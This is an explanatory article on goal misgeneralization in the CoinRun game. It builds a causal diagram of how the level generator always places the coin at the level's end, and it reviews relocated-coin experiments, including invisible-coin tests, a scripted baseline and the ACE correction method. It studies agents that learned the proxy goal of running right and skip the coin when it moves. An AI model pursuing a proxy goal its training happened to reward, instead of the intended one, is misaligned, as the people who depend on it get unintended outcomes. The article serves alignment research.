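# Why CoinRun agents learned to run right instead of collecting the coin: a causal diagram of the coin's placement

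## What is CoinRun, and how does its level generator place the coin?

CoinRun is a simple two-dimensional video game for testing how well learning programs handle situations they have not met before. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the left of a level, jumps over pits, dodges enemies and collects a coin at the far right.

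In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on such levels and tested them on levels with the coin in a random spot. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one, is called goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, the intended goal is to touch the coin, and nothing else earns a reward. Moving right and reaching the end of the level are proxy goals, which are different goals that earn the same reward in training. Because the reward matched the intended goal, an explanation has to begin with the program that placed the coin.

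### Agents, rewards and causal diagrams

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each timestep, the agent picks an action based on its observation of the game, and the game returns a new observation and a number called the reward. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on observations. For the CoinRun agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network that takes in a picture of the game and outputs a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the network to make actions more likely when they lead to better results than expected. The network receives pictures and rewards during training, but no description of the goal.

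Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method called Proximal Policy Optimization, as OpenAI's researchers had before them. In this kind of method, the network has two outputs, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy and chooses the actions. The critic predicts future reward, and training compares its predictions with what happened to judge whether an action turned out well or badly. The critic does not directly control the character's movements. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the actor and critic share most of their image-processing layers but have separate outputs, so they can in principle learn different things from the same experience.

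The critic's prediction task in CoinRun is unusually simple because there is only one reward. Training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per timestep, so a coin worth 10 points that the agent will touch after T timesteps counts as 10 × 0.999^T. Cobbe and colleagues put a near-perfect run at between 50 and 500 timesteps, depending on the level, so at the start of such a run the coin counts for between about 9.5 and 6.1 points. The critic's output therefore amounts to a discounted probability of finishing the level, as Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of what a CoinRun network detects in its images. The discount also gives the agent a slight incentive to finish quickly.

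A causal diagram shows which variables influence which. Each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that changing the first would change the second. In a diagram of a barometer, for example, arrows run from air pressure to the needle and from air pressure to storms. Pressure is a common cause of the two, so they vary together even though no arrow joins them. An intervention sets a variable by hand, which cuts its link to its usual causes. Pushing the needle to "fair" is an intervention, and it does not prevent the storm. None of the CoinRun papers contains a causal diagram, so a diagram of the coin's placement has to be reconstructed from their descriptions of the game.

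### The rules of the game

The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary buzzsaws, pacing enemies, and chasms with lava at the bottom. Touching a hazard kills the character immediately. There are also harmless crates that the character can land on. An episode ends when the character dies, when it touches the coin, or after 1,000 timesteps.

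The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. Cobbe and colleagues describe the reward as a fixed positive constant, and in the version that Langosco and colleagues used it is 10 points. The agent gets nothing for making progress or reaching the end of the level, and dying carries no penalty beyond the lost chance to collect the coin. An episode therefore scores either 10 or 0, and an agent's average score is ten times the share of levels it completes.

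The agent sees only part of the level, in a 64 by 64 pixel colour image that stays centred on the character and scrolls as the character moves. The end of the level comes into view only when the character gets close. Until then, an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that simply heads right must both get past the next obstacle in the same direction. Hilton and colleagues noticed that coins never appear in the left half of their agent's observations. This is because a coin at the far right is always ahead of the character, and touching it ends the episode. The network therefore gets no practice with a coin that it has already passed.

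A CoinRun agent can earn a good deal of reward before it learns to recognize anything. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), a later OpenAI paper, estimated the score trivially achievable in each of its games by training policies with the observations masked out. In CoinRun that score was 5 points out of 10, which means a policy that could not see the coin, walls or buzzsaws still collected the coin in roughly half of all levels. The paper does not describe how the policy played, but it probably headed right and jumped a lot. In Jumper, a platform game from the same paper in which the target may lie above or below the player, the corresponding score was 1 point out of 10 in the hard setting. The two games differ in other ways too, so the gap is not a clean measure of how much predictable placement helps.

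### How the level generator works

CoinRun uses procedural generation, meaning that a program, the level generator, builds each level from random numbers. An integer called the seed determines those numbers, so the same seed always gives the same level, and different seeds almost always give different levels. A "training set of 100,000 levels" is therefore a set of 100,000 seeds. According to OpenAI's documentation for *Procgen Benchmark*, the software package that now contains CoinRun, two settings define this set, the lowest seed and the number of levels.

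Cobbe and colleagues describe the generator's main steps in an appendix to the 2018 paper. Given a seed, the generator first draws a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty then influences how many sections the level has, how long and high each section is, and how often obstacles occur. Cobbe and colleagues found that this mixture of easy and hard levels was a useful curriculum, since an agent can earn its first rewards on the easy ones. For the later version of the game, the 2019 paper lists the generated features as the number of platform sections and their types, the location of crates, and the location and types of obstacles.

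The coin is not on that list because a fixed rule, the placement rule, puts it at the end of every level. Published descriptions of the rule are nearly the same. The coin "spawns on the far right" in the 2018 OpenAI paper and sits "at the far right of the level" in the 2019 one. Langosco and colleagues add that it always lies next to a wall in their training levels, and Hilton and colleagues mention that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Shah, Varma and colleagues, who ran their own experiments with the game for *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the default placement in the same terms. Neither OpenAI paper explains the order in which the code places the coin and the wall, or how it computes their coordinates.

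Two symbols make the rule easier to handle. Let E be the level end, the horizontal position at which a level stops, and let C be the coin position, also measured horizontally. Ignoring the small gap between the coin and the wall beside it, the ordinary placement rule is

C = E.

E and C vary from level to level but are always equal. A level with many long sections has a large E and therefore a large C, and a short level has small values of both.

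| Feature | Across ordinary CoinRun levels |
|---|---|
| Number, length and height of sections | Varies |
| Number, type and position of obstacles | Varies |
| Backgrounds and character artwork | Varies |
| Level end (E) | Varies with the sections |
| Coin position (C) | Varies, but always equals E |
| Starting point | Always the far left |
| Direction from start to coin | Always right |
| Number of coins | Always one |
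| What earns reward | Always the coin alone |

Putting the coin at the end of the level was a design choice that the genre did not require. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues write that their generators generally place things by picking uniformly among the valid locations, with occasional constraints for a particular game. In Maze, another of their games, the cheese can be at any spot in the maze. CoinRun's coin is an exception, as is the mushroom that the player collects in Ninja, which is also at the end of the level. OpenAI had also built a relative of CoinRun, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered at random. Placing the coin at the end is natural enough for a side-scrolling game, since it makes the player cross the whole level before getting the reward. The 2018 paper was about whether agents could cross levels they had never seen, and for that purpose the coin served as a finish line.

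### The 2018 version and the Procgen version

Some studies of CoinRun agents use the original 2018 game, and others use OpenAI's 2019 revision, which is the first of the 16 games in Procgen Benchmark. Both versions use the same rule to place the coin, but they look different on screen.

A player needs to know both where the character is and how fast it is moving to time a jump, but a single image shows only the position. In the original version, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues added the speed by painting two small squares in the upper left corner of the image, one for horizontal velocity and one for vertical velocity. The horizontal square is black when the character moves left at full speed and white when it moves right at full speed. The Procgen version leaves the squares out by default, which OpenAI says makes the game significantly more difficult.

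This matters when asking whether an agent learned to move right, because the original game shows rightward motion as a white square on the screen. Hilton and colleagues used that version and found that the feature in their network that responded to coins also responded strongly to the horizontal velocity square when it was white. They treat this as a case of one feature detecting unrelated things in different parts of the image. Langosco and colleagues adapted the Procgen version, which does not paint the square, and their network had no memory and saw one frame at a time. The square therefore cannot explain why their agents ran right, and findings about the inner workings of one group's agents may not apply to the other's.

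### Why 100,000 levels contain no coin away from the end

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million timesteps, in the game's hard setting. An average episode in the original version lasted about 100 timesteps, according to OpenAI's post *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*. If that is roughly right for the Procgen version too, each agent played about two million episodes. The coin was at the right-hand end of the level in all of them, because the generator always puts it there.

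A larger training set still includes no levels with the coin away from the end, because the seed does not affect the relation between the coin and the level end. A new seed gives new sections, new obstacles and a new end position E, and the placement rule then sets the coin's position C equal to that E. If the generator put the coin elsewhere in one level out of 10,000, a set of 100,000 levels would contain about ten such cases. Under the actual rule the probability is zero, so a set of any size contains none. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues drew their unlimited training levels from 2^32 possible seeds, a little over four billion, and none of those seeds produces a level with the coin in the middle.

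Because E changes from level to level, an agent trained on enough levels cannot succeed by memorizing one route or distance, which is what OpenAI's researchers wanted. Hilton and colleagues measured this effect by training agents on different numbers of levels. In one run, an agent trained on 100 levels completed 99.96% of those levels but only 61.81% of levels it had not seen. With 100,000 training levels, the figures were 99.57% and 99.25%. In a 100-level agent, the critic's prediction rose smoothly during the episode, which suggested to Hilton and colleagues that the agent had memorized the number of timesteps left until the end.

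That second pair of numbers doesn't establish that the agent has learned the game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues drew the training and test levels from the same generator, which is the right design for detecting memorization, but it also means that the coin's placement follows the same rule in both. Suppose one agent aims for the coin and another, equally skilled, aims for the end of the level. On every test level, both arrive at the same place and collect the same 10 points, so adding more test levels would not separate their scores.

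Langosco and colleagues write that the variety in Procgen's levels forces an agent to learn skills that work across many layouts, but is not enough to prevent goal misgeneralization, and that "diversity of a different sort is needed". For CoinRun, that means levels in which C and E differ. The Procgen package's documented settings control the number of levels, the difficulty, the backgrounds and the artwork, but not the coin's position, so both Langosco's group and Shah's had to modify the game to move the coin.

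## What causal diagram follows from the placement rule?

The equation C = E is symmetric, but in the level generator E determines C, not the reverse. If the generator builds a longer level, the coin ends up further right. If an experimenter places the coin halfway along, the level stays the same length. A causal diagram therefore has an arrow from E to C. The other arrows come from asking what else changes when one part of the game is changed.

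The resulting diagram is a reconstruction. The closest published diagram is in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), a paper on inferring what an agent intends from what it does, which discusses CoinRun agents. That diagram shows one timestep of a generic decision problem and has no node for the rule that places the coin. Its format still works here. Each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of the variables with arrows into it, chance enters from outside, and the agent's policy supplies the decision.

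### The arrows and their equations

Chance enters a CoinRun episode in two places. One is the seed, and the other is the policy's random choice of actions. The game adds no chance of its own, because Cobbe and colleagues made the result of every action deterministic in the 2019 version. Everything else follows from these two inputs:

1. Seed → difficulty (D). The seed determines whether D is 1, 2 or 3.
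2. Seed and D → layout and level end (E). The layout is the row of sections and obstacles that the character has to cross. A level stops where its last section stops, so E is in effect the sum of the section lengths: E = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ. Both the number of sections and their lengths depend on D.
3. E → end wall (W). W = E.
4. E → coin position (C). C = E, which is the ordinary placement rule.
5. Policy, layout, W and C → path. The path is the series of positions that the character passes through.
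6. Path and E → Finish. Finish = 1 if the path gets as far as E, and 0 if it does not.
7. Path and C → Touch. Touch = 1 if the path meets the coin, and 0 if it does not.
8. Touch → reward (R). R = 10 × Touch.

Training shapes only the arrows into the agent's path. The game draws both the wall and the coin on the screen, so a policy can respond to either, but it doesn't have to. A coin-seeker, which goes wherever the coin is, has an arrow from C to its path, and an end-seeker has one from W. A right-runner heads right and deals with whatever is in the way, so the coin's position doesn't affect where it tries to go, and the wall matters only because it eventually blocks the character.

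The diagram has no arrow from Finish to R. If someone deleted the coin from a level, the agent could reach the end and still score nothing. Finish and R are correlated in training because E influences both, Finish directly and R through the coin.

The list simplifies the game in two ways. First, the code may place the coin relative to the wall rather than the end of the level, in which case the arrows would run E → W → C. Moving the coin by hand has the same effect either way, so this difference does not matter for the relocated-coin tests.

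The other simplification is that the diagram treats the character's whole path as one variable. The path determines whether the character touches the coin, but touching the coin also ends the path. This appears to create a loop, which causal diagrams do not allow. A full diagram would avoid the loop by using a separate variable for the character's position at each timestep, so that touching the coin at timestep 80 would affect timestep 81 but nothing earlier.

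### Two readings of "common cause"

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions CoinRun in a discussion of causal confusion, in which a model learns to depend on spurious correlations in its training data. The placement rule cannot by itself produce such a correlation, although it is the obvious candidate for a common cause. The rule never varies in training, and the covariance of any variable with a constant is zero.

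E varies from one training level to the next, and W and C vary with it. E is therefore their common cause, like air pressure in the barometer example. Because W = E and C = E, the covariance of W and C equals the variance of E, and their correlation is exactly 1. The arrow from E to C, with its equation C = E, represents the placement rule.

The two goals are hard to tell apart because C equals E in every level, not because C and E are correlated across levels. If every level ended at position 35, C and E would be constants with no correlation, but touching the coin and reaching the end would still coincide every time. If the generator instead always put the coin five units short of the end, so that C = E − 5, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the goals would be distinguishable, because a coin-seeker would stop five units early while a right-runner could jump over the coin and carry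 on. The variation in E only prevents an agent from succeeding with a memorized distance.

The rule can become a variable, but only for someone who pools the training levels with the levels of a relocated-coin test. In the pool, some levels follow the ordinary rule and others follow a new one. Call the rule in force K. Then

C = E if K is the ordinary rule, and C = some other position if K is the new rule.

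K selects how C is set. Its only arrow goes into C. It has no arrow into E or W because changing the rule doesn't change the level's length.

Running right is rewarded because the coin is at the end, so the placement rule K is at the head of a chain, K → C → Touch → R. Someone might instead call K the common cause of "the coin is at the end" and "running right is rewarded", since in this pool both statements hold under one value of K and often fail under the other. But a common cause has separate arrows to its two effects. Neither reading settles whether statisticians would call the outcome confounding. An agent in ordinary training sees only one half of the pool, so K does not vary for that agent.

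### Why the two goals earn the same reward in training

The game gives a reward of 10 × Touch. A game that rewarded reaching the end instead would give 10 × Finish. An ordinary CoinRun episode can end in three ways, and the two rewards are equal in all three.

- The character touches the coin. It is then at position C, and since C = E, it is also at the end of the level. Both games pay 10.
- The character dies on the way. It has not got as far as the coin, so it has not got as far as the end. Both games pay 0.
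- The 1,000 timesteps run out. If the character had reached the end, it would have touched the coin and the episode would already be over. Both games pay 0.

So Touch = Finish in every training episode, for any seed and any policy. This holds even on levels that no player can complete, because Touch and Finish are then both 0. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of Procgen levels are solvable but do not guarantee it.

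The argument assumes that arriving at the end and touching the coin are the same event. In the real game, a character in mid-jump might pass above the coin before coming down to touch it, so the two rewards could fall a few timesteps apart. With a discount of 0.999 per timestep, this delay changes the value of the reward by well under 1%.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) state the same equality in *CoinRun*, a paper on getting an agent to consider both goals as candidates. They write R for the reward an agent receives when it first gets the coin, and R′ for the reward it receives when it first reaches the right-hand end. They treat R = R′ as obvious on levels with the coin at the end, and call them distinct once the coin's position is random.

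Suppose a programmer changed one line of the game so that it gave 10 points for reaching the end instead of for collecting the coin, and kept everything else the same, including the random numbers. Apart from the brief delay during a jump, the agent would see the same pictures, take the same actions and receive the same rewards at the same timesteps. The training method uses only those pictures, actions and rewards, so it would produce the same network. No one could tell from the rewards which of the two games the agent had played. This holds throughout training, because the equality does not depend on how well the agent plays.

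Something other than reward must then determine which goal the trained agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues say that the link between what the agent sees and the reward it receives is underspecified in CoinRun. In their view, the outcome depends on inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of a network and its training method to favor some solutions over others. *Goal Misgeneralization* also lists chance as a factor, for example in the random numbers a network starts from.

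Langosco and colleagues also compare the situation to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Two different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal in every situation the observer has seen, and then the observer can distinguish them only in a new situation. The same problem arises in CoinRun because the rewards agree in every training situation.

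Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define such situations generally in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "proxy non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal on that level is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy optimally. In their main example, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and the proxy is "go to the corner". Every ordinary CoinRun level meets the definition with "reach the end" as the proxy. It also meets a stronger condition, because the two rewards agree for bad policies as well as optimal ones.

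Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a theorem about training that falls slightly short of the best possible policy. If the share of levels that distinguish the goals is no larger than this shortfall, then some policy that training would accept pursues the proxy after deployment and does badly at the true goal. In ordinary CoinRun that share is zero, so even perfect training would not rule out the proxy. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy, only that one exists, and the authors say they are not modelling inductive bias.

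### How "move right" differs from "reach the end"

Moving right is never complete at any position, unlike reaching the end, which happens at one place and leaves nothing more to do. The difference is easy to miss in ordinary levels, because a character that keeps moving right reaches the end and touches the coin, which ends the episode.

The two goals differ when written as rewards. Suppose a game gave one point for each unit of progress to the right. A character that died at position 45 in a level of length 50 would earn 45 points, but it would earn nothing for touching the coin or reaching the end. Completing levels of length 20 and 50 would earn 20 and 50 points, whereas the coin gives 10 points in both. The proof that Touch equals Finish therefore does not extend to this reward, and using it in the game would change the training.

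The two objectives still agree in a looser sense. If we ignore the discount, any policy that gets as far right as an ordinary level allows also reaches the coin, so the best policies for moving right are among the best for touching the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues require exactly this of a non-distinguishing level. Langosco and colleagues call "move right" perfectly correlated with the intended objective in training. That is accurate for runs that complete the level, but a failed run can cover most of the distance and get no reward.

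In the diagram, an end-seeker's path responds to a sign of the end, such as the wall, but a right-runner's does not. A solid wall hides this difference because it stops both agents at E. Moving the coin does not separate them either, since neither is aiming for it. Telling them apart would take an intervention on the wall.

### Three levels, before and after the coin moves

Take three levels that end at positions 20, 35 and 50, with the character starting at 0. The units are arbitrary. A coin-seeker and a right-runner play all three, and both are skilled enough to survive every obstacle. Under the ordinary rule, C = E:

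| Level end (E) | Coin (C) | Coin-seeker | Right-runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | Stops at 20 with coin and end; 10 points | Stops at 20 with coin and end; 10 points |
| 35 | 35 | Stops at 35 with coin and end; 10 points | Stops at 35 with coin and end; 10 points |
| 50 | 50 | Stops at 50 with coin and end; 10 points | Stops at 50 with coin and end; 10 points |

The two agents' columns are identical. If an analyst recorded only where each agent stopped, a regression could not show whether the stopping point depends on C or on E, because the columns for C and E contain the same numbers.

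Now an experimenter sets C to 12 in all three levels and changes nothing else:

| Level end (E) | Coin (C) | Coin-seeker | Right-runner that misses the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | Stops at 12 with the coin only; 10 points | Gets to 20 without the coin; 0 points |
| 35 | 12 | Stops at 12 with the coin only; 10 points | Gets to 35 without the coin; 0 points |
| 50 | 12 | Stops at 12 with the coin only; 10 points | Gets to 50 without the coin; 0 points |

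The intervention removes the arrow from E to C and replaces the equation C = E with C = 12. Every other arrow stays in place, so the seed still sets the level's length, the wall is still at E, and the reward is still 10 × Touch. Touch and Finish were equal in every training episode, but they differ in all six runs here.

According to the diagram, the coin-seeker should now stop at the coin, whatever the length of the level, and the right-runner should still head for the end. The right-runner can still score, because position 12 lies on the way to all three level ends and the arrow from the path to Touch is still there, so the character may run into the coin by accident. The episode then stops at 12 with 10 points, as it does for the coin-seeker. If this happens on a fraction h of levels, the accidental-hit rate, the right-runner's average score is 10h. A relocated-coin test therefore has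 to compare an agent's score with 10h, because a score above zero doesn't show what the agent was aiming for.

Ward and colleagues base a general test of intention on interventions of this kind. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have changed its behaviour had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. For CoinRun, they consider placing the coin directly in front of the agent. An agent that was heading right to get the coin would then have no reason to continue to the end of the level, so an agent that continues anyway was not heading right for the coin. This tests whether the agent's path actually depends on C, as the arrow from C to the path allows. The diagram alone can't settle this, because it describes the game without specifying the agent's policy.

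Setting C to 12 is a cleaner intervention than the ones researchers have used. A fixed position works only if it is inside every level, which here means below 20. Shah's group instead set the coin's horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length, in steps of 10%, and then dropped the coin from there until it landed on something solid, as *Goal Misgeneralization* explains. The equation becomes

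C = uE,

where u is a random fraction. An intervention in Ward and colleagues' sense may replace a variable's equation with any other, including one that keeps some of the old causes, so this counts as an intervention too. But it alters the arrow from E to C without removing it, and the coin still tends to be further right in a longer level.

As the three levels show, part of the old link between C and E survives. If u takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 with equal probability, the correlation between C and E falls from 1 to about 0.46, and the coin is still exactly at the end in one level out of eleven. This does little harm to the test, because the goals need to differ only on most levels, and C is less than E in the other ten. But "random placement" is a loose description, since the coin's position is random within a level but still depends on the level's length.

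### What the agent never sees

An episode can in principle combine the two goals in four ways. Ordinary training levels produce only two of them:

| | Reaches the end | Does not reach the end |
|---|---|---|
| Touches the coin | Every completed level | Never happens |
| Does not touch the coin | Never happens | Every failed level |

The placement rule alone rules out the cases in both "never happens" cells. Because an episode ends when the agent reaches the coin, the agent also never spends time at the end of the level after the coin is gone.

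If CoinRun's coin disappeared when the character touched it and play continued until the 1,000 timesteps were up, the agent would collect its 10 points and then spend perhaps hundreds of timesteps beside the end wall, earning nothing. Touch and Finish would still be equal in every episode, so the proof above would still hold. But the critic, which learns to predict future reward, would have many examples of a wall with a coin beside it, followed by 10 points, and many of a wall without a coin, followed by none. For the critic to predict well, its predictions would have to depend on the coin, or on something else that changes when the coin disappears. In the actual game, the episode ends as soon as the agent earns the reward, so the critic never gets examples of the wall after the coin is gone.

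CoinRun-Platforms, a relative of CoinRun with several scattered coins, comes close to this imaginary version. It gives 1 point for each coin and a further 9 for collecting them all, and the episode ends only when the agent collects the last coin, runs out of time or dies. Cobbe and colleagues note that the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps. It must often pass through places where it has already taken the coin and no reward remains.

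A right-runner that misses a relocated coin ends up at the end wall with no reward and time remaining, a situation that ordinary training left out. Armstrong and colleagues show one of their trained agents jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. A page of recordings from Shah's group, *coinrun videos*, describes the same outcome for an agent trained with the coin only at the end, whose episode times out with zero reward. Langosco and colleagues do not let the agent learn during the test, so the missing reward cannot change its behavior, even after hundreds of timesteps at the wall.

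## What happens when the coin is moved at test time?

Between 2021 and 2024, four research groups trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels and then tested them on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents could still get past enemies and pits, but they did not go after the coin. The groups' results differ on whether seeing the coin affects where the agents go at all. Answering that requires knowing how often an agent that ignores the coin would run into it anyway.

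### The first relocated-coin test

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable location. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, and did so consistently across training runs with different random seeds.

The group also tested an agent it had not trained. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early account of the project, describes running OpenAI's published CoinRun model on the modified levels. Like the group's own agents, the model ran right to the end of the level unless it happened to hit the coin on the way. Jacob Hilton, first author of *Understanding RL Vision*, pointed out in a comment that OpenAI had trained its model on the original version of the game, whereas the modified levels came from the Procgen version.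 The test had therefore removed the velocity squares as well as moving the coin. The model could evidently cross a level without the squares, but its coin feature also responded to one of them, so their absence could have changed how it reacted to coins.

An episode on a relocated-coin level can end in three ways. The character touches the coin, or it reaches the end without the coin, or it dies or gets stuck before doing either. The reward is 0 in both of the last two cases, so the score alone can't show whether an agent lacked the skill to get the coin or was heading somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues counted the two kinds of failure separately:

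- Capability failure is the share of levels on which the agent dies or gets stuck. They measured it on the kind of levels the agent had trained on, where an agent with either goal has the same job to do.
- Goal misgeneralization is the share of levels on which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. They measured it on relocated-coin levels. An agent that gets to the end has survived the whole level, so lack of skill at surviving doesn't explain the missed coin.

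Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization formally. It occurs when an agent earns little reward, but its path is more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is following a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. They calculated these probabilities only for a small grid world and relied on the counts for CoinRun. In the grid world, paths to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for random wandering from an unfamiliar starting point.

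*Goal Misgeneralization* adds the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. As a provisional test, Shah's group asks whether a small amount of further training would produce that behaviour.

### Accidental hits

CoinRun levels are long and fairly narrow, so an agent that runs from one end to the other passes close to most places where a coin could be. The accidental-hit rate h is the product of two shares:

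h = a × b,

where a is the share of levels on which the agent survives as far as the coin, and b is the share of those levels on which it then touches the coin without aiming for it.

A raw success rate is misleading because skill affects how often an agent survives as far as the coin. Consider two agents that run right and don't respond to coins. The skilled one survives as far as the coin on 95% of levels and the clumsy one on 70%, and each bumps into the coin on 60% of the levels where it gets that far. The skilled agent therefore collects the coin on 57% of levels and the clumsy one on 42%. Someone who used the clumsy agent as the baseline for ignoring the coin would mistake this 15-percentage-point difference for interest in coins.

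The placement of the coin affects both shares. In the experiments by Shah's group, the coin always rests on something solid, often a surface that the character runs along. One coin in eleven is still at the far end, where any agent that finishes the level will collect it. A coin at the start of the level is probably easy to collect too. If the coin could also hang in the air, b would probably be lower. Two groups that place the coin differently could therefore get different success rates from identical agents.

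These rates need not be low. In the largest test, by Armstrong and colleagues, an ordinarily trained agent got the coin on 59.13% of levels. Saying that such an agent "ignores the coin" describes where it was heading, and its score alone is not evidence for or against that.

### Making the coin invisible

Shah's group, which worked at DeepMind, found a way to measure h for the very agent under test. They ran their agent on levels with the coin in varied positions, and then on levels where the coin was still there and still paid 10 points but did not appear in the picture. An agent can only hit an invisible coin by accident. Its success rate with the invisible coin is therefore its own h, and the effect of seeing the coin is the difference

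Δ = P(Touch when the coin is visible) − P(Touch when the coin is invisible).

For the agent trained with the coin always at the end, *Goal Misgeneralization* reports "nearly identical rewards" in the two conditions, so Δ was close to zero. Shah's group concluded that the agent earned its reward by hitting the coin at random on the way to the end.

Hiding the coin is a more precise intervention than moving it. In the causal diagram, the coin's position C has one arrow into the agent's path and another into Touch. Moving the coin can affect success through both arrows, because the agent may steer toward the coin or just happen to run into it. Hiding the coin removes the arrow into the path and leaves the arrow into Touch. The agent's skill and jumping habits stay the same, and the coins can stay where they were, so the effects of these factors cancel out when we subtract the success rate with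 invisible coins from the rate with visible ones. A coin-seeker that heads right until it sees a coin would score well with visible coins and much worse with invisible ones.

The test could have missed a small effect. Shah's group trained ten agents from different random seeds and evaluated each on 1,000 episodes. If all ten played that many episodes in both conditions and succeeded about half the time, chance alone would produce differences of up to roughly 1.4 percentage points in the average, and variation between training runs would add somewhat more. A coin-seeker's Δ would be far larger than that, but an agent that swerved toward the coin on one level in a hundred would be hard to distinguish from one that never did. Opposite effects could also cancel, for instance if seeing the coin drew the agent in on some levels and made it jump at the wrong moment on others.

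Shah's group trained its agents with V-MPO, whereas Langosco and colleagues used PPO, and trained them on about a thousand times as many levels, almost 100 million. As expected, the extra levels did not help with the coin, since the placement rule is the same for every seed. The result also shows that the failure isn't specific to PPO.

The network also had a memory, a 256-unit LSTM that carries information from one timestep to the next. Langosco and colleagues' network saw one frame at a time, so once a coin it had jumped over scrolled off the screen, it had no record of it. The agents with memory ran past the coin as well, so a lack of memory does not cause the failure. Their memory may not have held any information about coins, since ordinary training gives no practice with a coin that the agent has passed. A lack of memory is also a poor explanation for the most common kind of miss, in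 which the character goes over a coin that is in plain view ahead.

### A scripted agent as the yardstick

Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent with the same number of levels and timesteps as Langosco and colleagues, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin relocated. It got the coin 59.13% of the time. For comparison, they wrote a simple program that ignores the picture and chooses at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. The program got the coin 55.50% of the time.

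If both agents played 50,000 levels, the sampling error on the gap of 3.63 percentage points is about 0.6 points either way, so the gap is real. The scripted agent runs into enemies and lava that the trained agent avoids, so its a is lower. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that this explains the whole gap. The comparison can't confirm that, because the agents also jump at different moments and so differ in b. A trained agent that clears every obstacle with a high jump might pass over coins that a less skilled agent would hit. To find out what the trained agent was doing, Armstrong and colleagues watched it play and saw it continue right past the coin.

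A success rate near 60% means little on these levels, because the scripted agent, which has no vision, came within four points of a network trained for 200 million timesteps.

### Relocated levels without rewards

Armstrong and colleagues mainly wanted to correct the agent's goal. Their four-step method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), starts with an agent trained on ordinary levels and exposes it to levels with a relocated coin, without information about what earns a reward there.

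1. During ordinary training, the agent stores examples of situations that led to a reward and situations that didn't. Each example contains the last two images and a grey bar that encodes the action.
2. The agent explores 50 relocated-coin levels, moving mostly right, and saves the images from the first 50 timesteps of each. It receives no rewards.
3. ACE compares the new images with the stored examples and produces two candidate reward functions. In the experiment, one corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
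4. The agent shows a person two images, one typical of a high score under each candidate, and the person picks the right one. The agent then trains for 100,000 timesteps on relocated-coin levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

The resulting agent got the coin on 71.70% of 50,000 test levels. A "prudent" version skipped the one-bit human choice between the two candidates and trained on their average. It got the coin on 65.42%.

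| Agent | Coin collected on relocated-coin levels |
|---|---|
| Scripted right-mover | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, no human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the best result as a more than four-fold improvement, since the ACE agent scores 16.20 points above the scripted agent and the standard agent scores only 3.63 points above it. That ratio is unreliable because the standard agent's lead may come entirely from surviving longer. If so, none of its lead comes from coin-seeking, and a ratio can't describe the improvement. The 12.57-point difference between ACE and the standard agent is easier to interpret. ACE's extra training was only a two-thousandth of the original amount, so better obstacle-dodging probably explains little of this difference. Recordings also show the ACE agent turning back for a coin in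 the situation where the standard agent stays at the wall.

ACE is proprietary, and the company behind it, Aligned AI, took part in the only published test. The paper does not explain the calculation in step 3, the main part of the method, so other researchers can't reproduce it from the description. The agent still missed the coin on 28% of levels.

Despite those limits, the experiment is relevant to the causal diagram because it separates the coin from the end of the level, which ordinary levels never do. A few unrewarded levels where they were apart were enough for ACE to distinguish the two candidate goals, but not to choose between them, because both still fitted all the reward information the agent had. Either a person had to specify the intended goal or the agent had to compromise between the two. The result also partly meets the capability condition that Shah's group proposed, since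 a short period of further training made an agent that ran right collect more coins.

### A 2024 rerun and the later literature

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a new PPO agent on ordinary levels and tested it on 1,000 seeds of Langosco and colleagues' modified game. This agent also ignored the coin. They wanted to know whether it could recognize that something was wrong and ask for help from a second agent, trained on relocated coins, which would then choose the next action.

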